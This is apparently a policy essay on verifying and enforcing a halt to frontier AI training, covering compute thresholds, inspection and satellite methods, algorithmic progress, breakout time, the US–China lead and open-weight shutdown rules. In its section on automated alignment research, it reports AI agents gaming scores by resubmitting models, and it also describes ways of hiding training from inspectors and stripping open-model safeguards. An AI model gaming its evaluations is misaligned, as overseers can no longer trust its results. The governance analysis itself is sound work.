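| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 290 megawatts | 8 years |

The power figures assume about a kilowatt per chip, including cooling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would leave groups of up to about 16 chips unmonitored, and a group of 16 would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

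Newer chips shorten these times. Nvidia's B200 does a little over twice as many operations a second as the H100 at the same numerical precision, so about 1,300 B200s could do the 10²⁵-operation run in 100 days. The B200 also does more operations per unit of electricity, so the same run fits in a smaller building. Because chips differ in speed, researchers often count hardware in H100-equivalents.

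Published proposals would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A ban at 10²⁷ would be the easiest to enforce, because a run that large would need 290,000 chips, which draw as much electricity as more than 200,000 American homes. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimated only that the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶, so this ban might not have stopped anything developers had done by then. A ban at 10²⁴ would stop a great deal of training but would be harder to enforce, because a run that size would need only 290 chips, which could fit into a few rooms.

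### Ways of checking

Governments would have to make sure that known chips do only permitted work, bring new chips into the system, and find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated dozens of verification methods by how soon they could work. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogued 28 methods for checking a ban on research. The time estimates below come mostly from the 2024 survey. They are based on the assumption that there is as much political will as the United States had after the attacks of September 2001, which Scher and Thiergart call very optimistic.

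| Method | How soon it could work | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Within a year | Smuggled chips and many of those sold earlier are missing from it |
| Inspectors and cameras at data centres | Within a year or two | They cover only sites that governments know about |
| Satellite images and power records | Now | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Chips that report their own location | Two to four years | Someone extracts the secret key that identifies a chip |
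| Tamper-proof hardware that monitors a chip's work | Two to five years | A state breaks it, or its maker leaves a hidden weakness |
| AI-assisted review of training code | Similar tools exist for finding bugs | The company submits the wrong code, or the reviewing model misses a violation |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Now | Very few people know, or those who know are too frightened to talk |

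Records of who owns the world's frontier AI chips have a large gap. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners, but a violator who gathered 1% of them in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months.

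Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large chiller plants or rows of cooling towers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site a tenth that size has cooling equipment that looks like the units on a hospital or supermarket roof, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

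The 10²⁵ run takes 3 megawatts, well below the 10-megawatt level. Satellites would therefore probably miss a site where a developer trained a model large enough for EU law to presume that it poses systemic risk. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But a government that disguised its site might hide 10,000 chips or more.

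Inspectors at a site still have to work out whether the chips are training a model or running one, because the same chips can do both. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Measuring power use is not enough either, because a determined developer who accepted slower training could make the readings look like those from running a model.

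Scher and Thiergart describe two better tests. In the first, the operator logs every job, and inspectors rerun a sample of them in a separate data centre to see whether the results match. Both governments would have to trust that data centre with model weights and code, which may be among their most valuable secrets.

The second test uses the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large corrections to the model's weights, whereas a model answering questions in text sends out little more than its answers. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only a slow connection between groups. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. This would need only existing network equipment, cameras and inspections, and nobody would have to reveal any code. But it would hamper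 image and video services, and it would stop working if developers learned to train with much less communication between chips.

Newer designs are meant to work without a trusted data centre. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes combining taps on network cables with repeated calculations and physical monitoring. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a related proposal, sets the sensible standard that any cheating in such a system should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter.

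None of this is ready for use between hostile states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that the mechanisms a treaty would most need, such as meters on chips and hardware off-switches, were still at the research stage. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang say that compute rules for now depend on what companies report about themselves. David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, concludes in his review *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres until the new tools allowed them to reopen.

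Governments may not yet be able to reliably stop training without also stopping much of the use of AI. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is switched off, but a hospital then cannot use it to run a model. Better verification would make a halt much less disruptive and more trustworthy.

### What wears a compute limit down

The draft treaty was written using an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, but it may fall much faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho estimates that it falls about tenfold a year, counting better data as well as better algorithms, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

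Suppose a regulator bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP because a model of that size would be dangerous. To keep banning models of the same ability, it would have to lower the limit to 10²⁴ after one year and 10²³ after two. The number of H100s that could train such a model in 100 days would shrink like this:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
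|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2,900 | 1,450 | 720 | 360 |
| Threefold | 2,900 | 960 | 320 | 110 |
| Tenfold | 2,900 | 290 | 29 | 3 |
| Fiftyfold | 2,900 | 58 | 1 | Less than 1 |

Ho's best guess is that a violator would need a small data centre at first and a few servers two years later. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who designed the Compute Pause Button, suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limit. If the panel met once a year, the limit could be ten times too high by the next meeting.

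The estimates vary so much because few developers publish how much compute they used. One older study, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold each year. Direct comparisons between models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave yearly falls from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but the researchers considered the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the requirement halves every two months.

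Progress during a halt would probably be slower than these figures suggest, because they mostly measure the resources a developer needs to match a level of capability that another has already reached. Followers can train on a stronger model's answers, but a violator trying to build something stronger than any existing model could not.

Many improvements also help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new model designs and found that a decade of better algorithms might have made tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP only 20 times more efficient, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for large models. Part of the measured progress therefore came from the growth in training runs, which a halt would stop. The last rows of the table are probably too pessimistic if developers stopped building larger models, though even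 a threefold fall would make a fixed limit ineffective within a few years.

Spreading training across many sites also weakens a limit, because each site can be small enough to escape monitoring even though the total compute needed stays the same. Companies and independent groups keep publishing methods that need less communication between sites. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that governments could restrict the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring starts, or have internet providers look for unusual traffic. Lowering the size threshold would bring in many more small owners, and a capable adversary might evade the traffic checks.

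Developers can also improve a model after its first large training run. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests. A finished model can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer on them. This takes more inference but no training, so a limit on training compute would not cover it. Reaching a dangerous level of capability this way might still take a large cluster, in which case inspectors would at least know what kind of site to check.

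The most serious problem is AI that can do AI research. Barnett says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a single copy can run on only a few. Anyone with the weights and a modest number of chips could use the model to develop better training methods. Governments would then have to monitor inference as well as training, in far more places.

### Checking a ban on research

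The draft treaty would restrict research as well as training, and Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Those limits are harder to check than limits on training because the experiments are so small. Scher cites a study which found that developers could have worked out about half of the methods behind two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

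Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model, however, so researchers eventually need a bigger test. Scher therefore gives priority to reviewing the code of every training run on monitored chips for methods that inspectors have not seen before. A secret team could still invent a method on a few chips, but trying it on a large monitored cluster would carry some risk of discovery.

Within known companies, he favours automated review of code and of what people ask models to do. AI reviewers could report only suspected violations, so companies would not have to show their secrets to foreign inspectors. Human inspectors could also work inside the companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

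To detect secret projects, Scher relies most on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people could contribute much to frontier research, so a government could not easily recruit a strong team without anyone noticing. Rewards might persuade insiders to talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An insider in a dictatorship would also need asylum, probably for their whole family.

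Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its present level. If research fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold yearly improvement would shrink to 26% a year. Progress would probably slow less than that, because many researchers now duplicate one another's work. Still, a ban could make a compute limit much more effective even if some people broke the ban.

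Those calculations assume that people do the research. If models take over most of the work, a secret project might need only chips, weights and a handful of people. It would involve fewer salaries and visas, and whistleblowers, the best tool available now, would be much less useful because fewer people would know about the project. A government could also use the monitoring to suppress legitimate research or watch its opponents.

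### *The Closing Window*

Barnett, who like Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. He defines that ability as the capacity to impose sufficient restrictions if major governments came to believe that the risks were unacceptable. He lists fifteen ways of losing it, in four groups:

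- governments lose track of chips, or can no longer trust the monitoring;
- training limits stop working, for the reasons described above;
- somebody builds or releases a catastrophically dangerous model;
- politics gets in the way, for example because society depends on AI, companies lobby against limits, or states refuse inspections.

He classifies five of the fifteen as almost impossible to reverse. Nobody can uninvent a better training method, and even a government that had deleted every copy of a model could not prove it to a rival. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. By contrast, a government that refuses inspections today could accept them next year.

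This is why Barnett wants to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. He also thinks nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance, because researchers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities or say how many missing chips are too many. He recommends that governments start now with steps that would not halt AI development: tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, paying for monitoring technology, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and talking to rivals.

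The argument is strongest for inexpensive steps. A government that thinks a halt is a bad idea today might still spend a little to keep the option open, and good chip records would also help it enforce export controls. The argument is weaker as a guide to when to act. If nobody can predict the point of no return, a government could use the same reasoning to act in any year, however early.

A halt on training may also already be too late to prevent some of the danger. Barnett's plan, like the draft treaty, permits inference on existing models, because he assumes they are not catastrophically dangerous. But he defines catastrophically dangerous models to include any that can substantially help build a more harmful one, and today's models may already meet that definition. He thinks containing such a model might be prohibitively difficult.

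### Setting the limit by breakout time

Negotiators faced a similar problem with Iran's nuclear program. The 2015 agreement restricted Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb. This period, called the breakout time, was meant to give other countries enough time to notice and respond.

Some advocates of an AI pause would set its limits by breakout time, meaning how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to build a dangerous model starting from a permitted one, as well as by whether the permitted model is itself dangerous. One version calls for a breakout time of two to three years, in the hope that the true figure would be at least one year even if the estimate was badly wrong. Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by letting each organisation hold fewer chips. If someone published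 a much better training method, they would tighten one or both limits.

Breakout time depends on how quickly training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods, and a violator has 10,000 hidden H100s. If methods never improved, training would take eight years. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the violator would finish soonest by waiting about 15 months for better methods and then training for five months, a breakout time of 1.7 years. If it fell threefold a year, the breakout time would be 2.9 years. If a ban on research slowed improvement to 26% a year, it would be about seven years. On these assumptions, restricting research gains more time than anything else regulators could do, but it is also among the hardest things to check.

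Breakout time is a better target than a fixed number of operations because it accounts for how quickly a violator could move. But nobody can calculate it for AI with much confidence. Inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges and work out how much uranium they would enrich in a month. An AI regulator would have to forecast both the compute a dangerous model needs and the speed of research, and estimates of research speed alone differ by a factor of 25 or more.

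Existing models also pose a practical problem for the proposal. Some supporters think fully automated AI research is only one or two years away, which is already less than the breakout time they want, so they would have companies destroy the weights of their strongest models. Barnett points out that nobody could verify that the companies had done so.

### A stop of weeks at known companies

Most of these difficulties take time to develop. Even if the compute needed fell tenfold each year, it would fall by only about a quarter in six weeks, so a limit would lose little of its effect. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres, and the companies that train frontier models are well known, so inspectors would not have to search the world for hidden sites.

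To cheat on a large scale, a company would have to train on tens of thousands of chips and hide the work from its engineers, its cloud suppliers and any auditors. Auditors could compare the log of jobs with the number of chips, read the code for a sample of jobs, and interview staff. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different parts of a company sign a statement that no prohibited work is under way. Signed statements would not stop a determined government, but few engineers would risk prosecution to keep a training run going for another month. If auditors still could not tell training from inference, the company could switch off the share of its chips it normally uses for research and keep serving customers with the rest.

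The United States does not yet have people in place to check whether companies have halted training. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Those auditors could form the basis of a check on training if companies gave them access to records of training jobs, which outsiders lacked during OpenAI's two pauses. They would also need some protection from the companies that pay them.

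With that access, governments could probably verify a short stop to large training runs using existing methods. They could not rule out small experiments, and researchers would go on thinking and writing, but neither matters much for an emergency pause to repair a security flaw. Enforcement is also easier inside one country, where a court can order a company to open its records or switch off its machines. The US government mainly lacks a law that lets it order the halt, since even the AI Kill Switch Act does not list training among the activities it could stop.

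### A halt of years across states

A halt of several years would give violators time to gather chips, improve their methods and build small sites. Governments would also have to inspect each other's military data centres, or find another way to be confident about what is inside them.

Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, argues that a pause would fail because it could not be verified. Washington would not accept a freeze unless it could confirm that China was complying, he says, and nobody can inspect a model as they would a nuclear reactor. He notes that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was producing advanced chips for Huawei within a year of tighter American export controls.

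He is right about models, but inspectors would mainly be looking for chips. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces under the START treaties while deeply distrusting each other. SMIC's chips show that export controls may fail to stop a country from making its own chips, but not that it could build a chip factory in secret. A treaty signed by China would also put inspectors in SMIC's factories.

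The level of assurance needed depends on the purpose of the halt. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. A company with a million H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days, while a violator with 10,000 hidden H100s would need nine and a half months. Limiting violators to sites of that size would come close to this standard, and governments could probably do it now against anyone who was not hiding very carefully. This level of assurance would be enough to end the open race to build ever larger models.

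Verification would not be enough for people who believe that a single superintelligence could destroy humanity. They need confidence that nobody anywhere will build one, and that confidence would decline each year that research continued. Tamper-proof hardware might restore some of that confidence, but not for several years, and it would do nothing about chips that inspectors never found.

Inspectors would also have to act before training finished, because afterwards nobody could prove that the violator had deleted the model. In the example, that leaves nine and a half months to notice the site, get permission to enter and persuade the country to stop. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected member has no right to refuse. No country has demanded such an inspection since the convention came into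 force in 1997.

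## Whether a pause would buy useful time or hand the lead to others

A government that could verify and enforce a halt would still have to decide whether to order one. That decision depends on what safety researchers could achieve during the halt and how far rivals not bound by it would advance.

### The 2023 case that a pause would backfire

In the 2023 debate, opponents of a pause argued that it could leave the world in more danger. They said engineers make things safe mostly by building them, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause would have confined safety researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which opponents thought developers could already control fairly well. They pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study, worked mainly on theory and made little progress.

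Opponents also expected an overhang, because most proposals did not restrict chip research. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause. Developers could then train much stronger models almost at once, leaving researchers little time to find and fix faults.

Finally, they thought the researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs in countries that had not paused, and that those countries' governments would invest heavily while their rivals were paused. They also expected some laboratories at home to continue in secret, using rented foreign chips.

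Researchers limited to today's agents for a year would have plenty to study, so the objection that existing models are too weak for useful safety research is now much less persuasive. Amodei compares studying the dangers of AI on 2023 models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The objection still applies to a pause of decades, because some faults may appear only in stronger models.

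The overhang has become a bigger problem. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grows at the same rate, a company that stopped training but kept buying chips would have about 2.5 times as much computing power after one year and about six times as much after two. If research also continued, better methods would add to this. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls tenfold each year. At that rate, the first training run after a one-year pause could be equivalent to a run 25 times as large as the last one before it. The real figure would probably be lower, because researchers find fewer improvements when they can't test them in large runs.

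But an overhang doesn't make AI more advanced than it would have been without the pause. Developers who had never stopped would have had the same chips, probably better methods, and a series of intermediate models to learn from. The danger is that progress arrives in one step when the pause ends. A regulator could avoid this by raising the training limit gradually, though opponents in 2023 doubted that politicians would keep to a careful schedule. A moratorium on new data centres, like the one Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez have proposed, would reduce the build-up of chips.

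The AI Futures Project worries about the overhang mainly under an international agreement, because a huge stock of chips could be ready for use if the agreement collapsed. Its scenario *AI 2040* therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", apparently so that no country could break the agreement and race ahead with the chips it had saved.

Nobody has tested the prediction that work would move abroad, because no country has halted frontier training. Researchers can change countries much more easily than data centres can. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, the one rival that could plausibly take the lead.

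### What extra months can yield

The companies spent the short pauses of 2026 mostly on security work, which they knew how to do but needed staff and time for. Getting a model to behave well is a research problem, so extra months are less certain to help.

The best evidence that AI can speed up this research comes from an August experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Teams of five AI agents worked on ten faults, one at a time. The faults included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks.

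Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five public tests of the fault. A method that failed to improve even one of the tests scored zero overall, and the program disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

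The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

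Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. It uses the agents' best result from roughly 150 attempts at each fault, whereas the people could not test or revise their ideas.

In a further experiment, closer to frontier conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and was allowed to change only the training data. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through all of Anthropic's safety training.

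If these results carry over to more serious faults, a few months are worth much more now than in 2023, provided that the pause allows this kind of research. A 30-minute trial on one chip takes less than 10¹⁸ FLOP at the rates used earlier, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require a report. A halt on frontier training would not affect this research. A shutdown of existing models would stop it, because the agents are existing models. A rule that sent all of a company's compute to outside customers would also stop it, at least inside that company.

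All ten faults already had public tests. Agents have no test to optimize against when nobody has noticed a fault, or when only a future model will have it. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. They warn that an agent trying harder to hide its cheating might manipulate the tests themselves.

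Some faults may also appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, which would slow the experiments. Five agents can try 150 methods in two days when each trial is short. If each trial took three days, the same search would last three months. A company could run more agents at once, but each would then have fewer earlier results to build on. In one small comparison, agents that could not read each other's findings did noticeably worse.

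Chen and colleagues therefore expect that safety may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. This is a good argument for slowing capability work so that safety research could catch up. But the experiment doesn't show that Amodei's extra year or two would be enough to deal with the faults that people fear most.

### How far behind China is

American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would "cede the frontier to China", as Axios put it. The size of the American lead depends heavily on the measure. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%.

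Later that month Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions to its main index. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. The same model, unchanged, ranks twelfth on the new one, with 47 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65, according to 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*. 祁 thinks the old tests had hidden a gap in the ability to do long, independent work, which matters most if AI is to build its own successors.

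A lead measured in months is more useful for judging a pause than one measured as a percentage. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a scale designed for comparing models over time and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November and 93 days by 3 December, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI measures a longer lag on its own index, averaging seven months since 2023 and ranging from four to 14. These figures cover only public models. Laboratories in both countries may have stronger unreleased ones, so the true lead could be longer or shorter.

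China's clearest disadvantage is in chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. From the cooling equipment, they estimated that its four AI buildings can power 286 megawatts of computing hardware. They used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips probably fill the three buildings already in operation, and estimated their computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

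Even so, 81,000 H100-equivalents are enough to train a very large model. If Huawei's chips ran at the 40% of capacity assumed earlier for Nvidia's, Horinger could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks and one of 10²⁷ in about a year. Colossus 2 could complete the larger run in under four weeks. The chip shortage slows Chinese companies and leaves them less compute for experiments, but it would not keep them from eventually surpassing the best American models if American development paused.

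The gap between the two largest sites is also a poor measure of the gap between the countries as a whole. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, though much of that capacity may hold ordinary servers. The difference in chip production is much larger. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much total compute as Nvidia, and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

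Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported in October that these companies would have remote access to about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, about twelve times Horinger's capacity, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

The United States restricted this route on 19 November. The new rule, described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Because the rule applies to the chips, it seems to avoid the question of whether remote use counts as an export, which complicated the June order against Anthropic.

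Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Licences may prevent a complete loss, but the government and American AI companies also acted against chip smuggling and distillation in November (Parekh, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, 2026). The result could be a lag of up to nine months, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

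### Whether an American slowdown would slow China too

The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the lead because Chinese companies would have less to copy if American models stopped improving. Chinese companies distil American models, use training methods that Americans discovered, and may steal both the models and the methods.

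The group adds that American companies are far from able to keep out a foreign intelligence service. If a company races to build superhuman AI, China might therefore steal it within a few weeks. If companies slowed down and spent the time on security, the United States could have a larger lead when it mattered most.

The strength of this argument depends on where Chinese models get their abilities. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate homegrown sources (China's own chips, researchers and data) from American ones, which include smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models as assistants. They want forecasters to estimate how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down.

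Nobody has reliably measured how much Chinese laboratories' progress depends on American work. *America First* calls it very plausible that pacing in the United States would slow open models elsewhere. But it also credits Chinese laboratories with several techniques that American ones now use, and says American outputs probably don't explain all of the abilities of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that in one year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. To stay fairly close on such budgets, these companies must be using their chips very efficiently, and they would keep that skill during an American pause.

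The effect would also be slow to appear. A halt on training would leave existing models on sale, so Chinese companies could keep distilling Claude Fable 5.2 until they had learned what they could from it. A rule that diverted American compute to customers might make distillation cheaper. Any stronger unreleased models would still be on companies' servers, and a pause without better security would give thieves more time to steal them.

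If the November restrictions work, China will fall further behind, and the United States could pause for longer without losing its lead. But a pause would then slow China less, because a Chinese company that has already lost access to American models would lose little more when those models stopped improving. Assuming both a nine-month lead and a large further slowdown in China would partly count the same effect twice.

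Beijing could also speed up in response. It could move chips from serving customers to training, or offer jobs to American researchers whose projects had stopped, as opponents of a pause predicted in 2023.

### How long one country could pause

Suppose the United States leads by seven months, meaning China would need seven months at its present pace to reach today's American level. American officials want to keep two months of that lead in reserve because they cannot see unreleased Chinese models and companies need time to restart. The United States can then halt for five months if China keeps its present pace, or for ten if China slows to half that pace.

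The longest possible halt is the lead minus the reserve, divided by China's pace during the halt as a fraction of its present pace. With a two-month reserve, this gives:

| American lead | Longest halt if China keeps its pace | Longest halt if China slows to half its pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| 7 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 9 months | 7 months | 14 months |

The AI Futures Project's estimates imply that China would advance at a third to two-thirds of its present pace. With the same reserve, the year the group expects shrinks to six to nine months.

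If China keeps its pace, the United States could slow down for longer than it could halt, but it would gain no more time. At half speed, its seven-month lead would take ten months to fall to two months. US development would then be five months behind its original schedule, as it would be after a five-month halt.

A pause of a few weeks would not end the American lead on any of these figures. If every American company stopped for eleven days, they would use up about an eighth of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured. Six weeks would use up nearly half of it, which might still be reasonable if they had found a serious security flaw. The United States could halt alone for a year and stay ahead only if its lead were longer than most current estimates show, or if China slowed to less than half its pace.

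The United States could not repeat a long pause until it had rebuilt its lead, so the timing matters. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing makes sense from about when AI fully automates software engineering. Waiting until then would save the lead for a more dangerous period. But a government might have changed its mind by then, or officials might recognise the moment only after it had passed.

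### Chinese interest in limits

The AI Futures Project thinks that if the United States slowed down, China might do the same without a treaty, because its government also wants AI development to be safe.

Chinese officials and official publications have recently shown more concern about AI risk. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set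 safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

The two governments have also begun to cooperate directly. Around a state visit in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed these steps in a footnote to his November essay.

None of this commits China to stop or slow AI development. The essay shows that the party is willing to publish the warning, but the essay is not a policy. Safety standards could apply to every stage of a model's life cycle without limiting its capabilities. A hotline lets one government tell the other that an AI system has escaped, but both remain free to keep training models.

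China also has its own reason to refuse a freeze at present levels, which would preserve the American lead. Amir asks, in an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, whether China would pause while American companies were ahead. A common ceiling above both countries' best models would let China catch up, so the United States would probably prefer the freeze and China the ceiling.

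Amir expects more from measures that benefit each side whatever the other does, such as crisis communication. The hotline is one such measure and might build some trust, but a published limit on training or an invitation to inspect a site like Horinger would be much better evidence that China was prepared to hold back.

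## Whether open-weight models would be caught

Many of the Chinese models that worry US officials are open-weight. After Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, an agreement between the US and China could have stopped the company from training a successor, but it could not have withdrawn those weights.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A company can stop a model it hosts by shutting down its machines, but it permanently loses that ability once it publishes the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". Anyone who downloads the weights can copy them, pass them on and run the model offline, and the developer usually doesn't know who these people are.

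The safeguards are not permanent either. A user can cheaply fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new data) until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which users weakened a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it to their own work, and standard tests often missed the change. Licences do not solve this problem. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

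The biggest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, and one H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least 13 chips, or in practice two servers of eight. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Renting them at $2 an hour per chip costs $32 an hour. Most people would rather pay a company that already hosts the model. A government could therefore cut off most ordinary users by ordering a few hosting companies to stop, but a criminal group with two servers could keep running the model.

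A law that required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model would forbid them to publish weights, even if it never mentioned open models. A few words in a definition could limit the requirement to copies the developer controls, which would leave developers free to publish.

### The dispute over SB 1047

In 2024, California legislators debated the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, wanted developers to put in place the means for a "full shutdown" before they began training.

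Early drafts of the bill defined a full shutdown to include all copies of a model, and models derived from it, on computers in a person's possession or control. They did not say that this person had to be the developer. Open-source programmers feared that nobody could comply after releasing a model. The bill's "limited duty exemption" would have let developers avoid most of its duties for models they judged safe, but a committee of the California State Assembly proposed removing it. Without that exemption, the shutdown definition mattered for every covered model.

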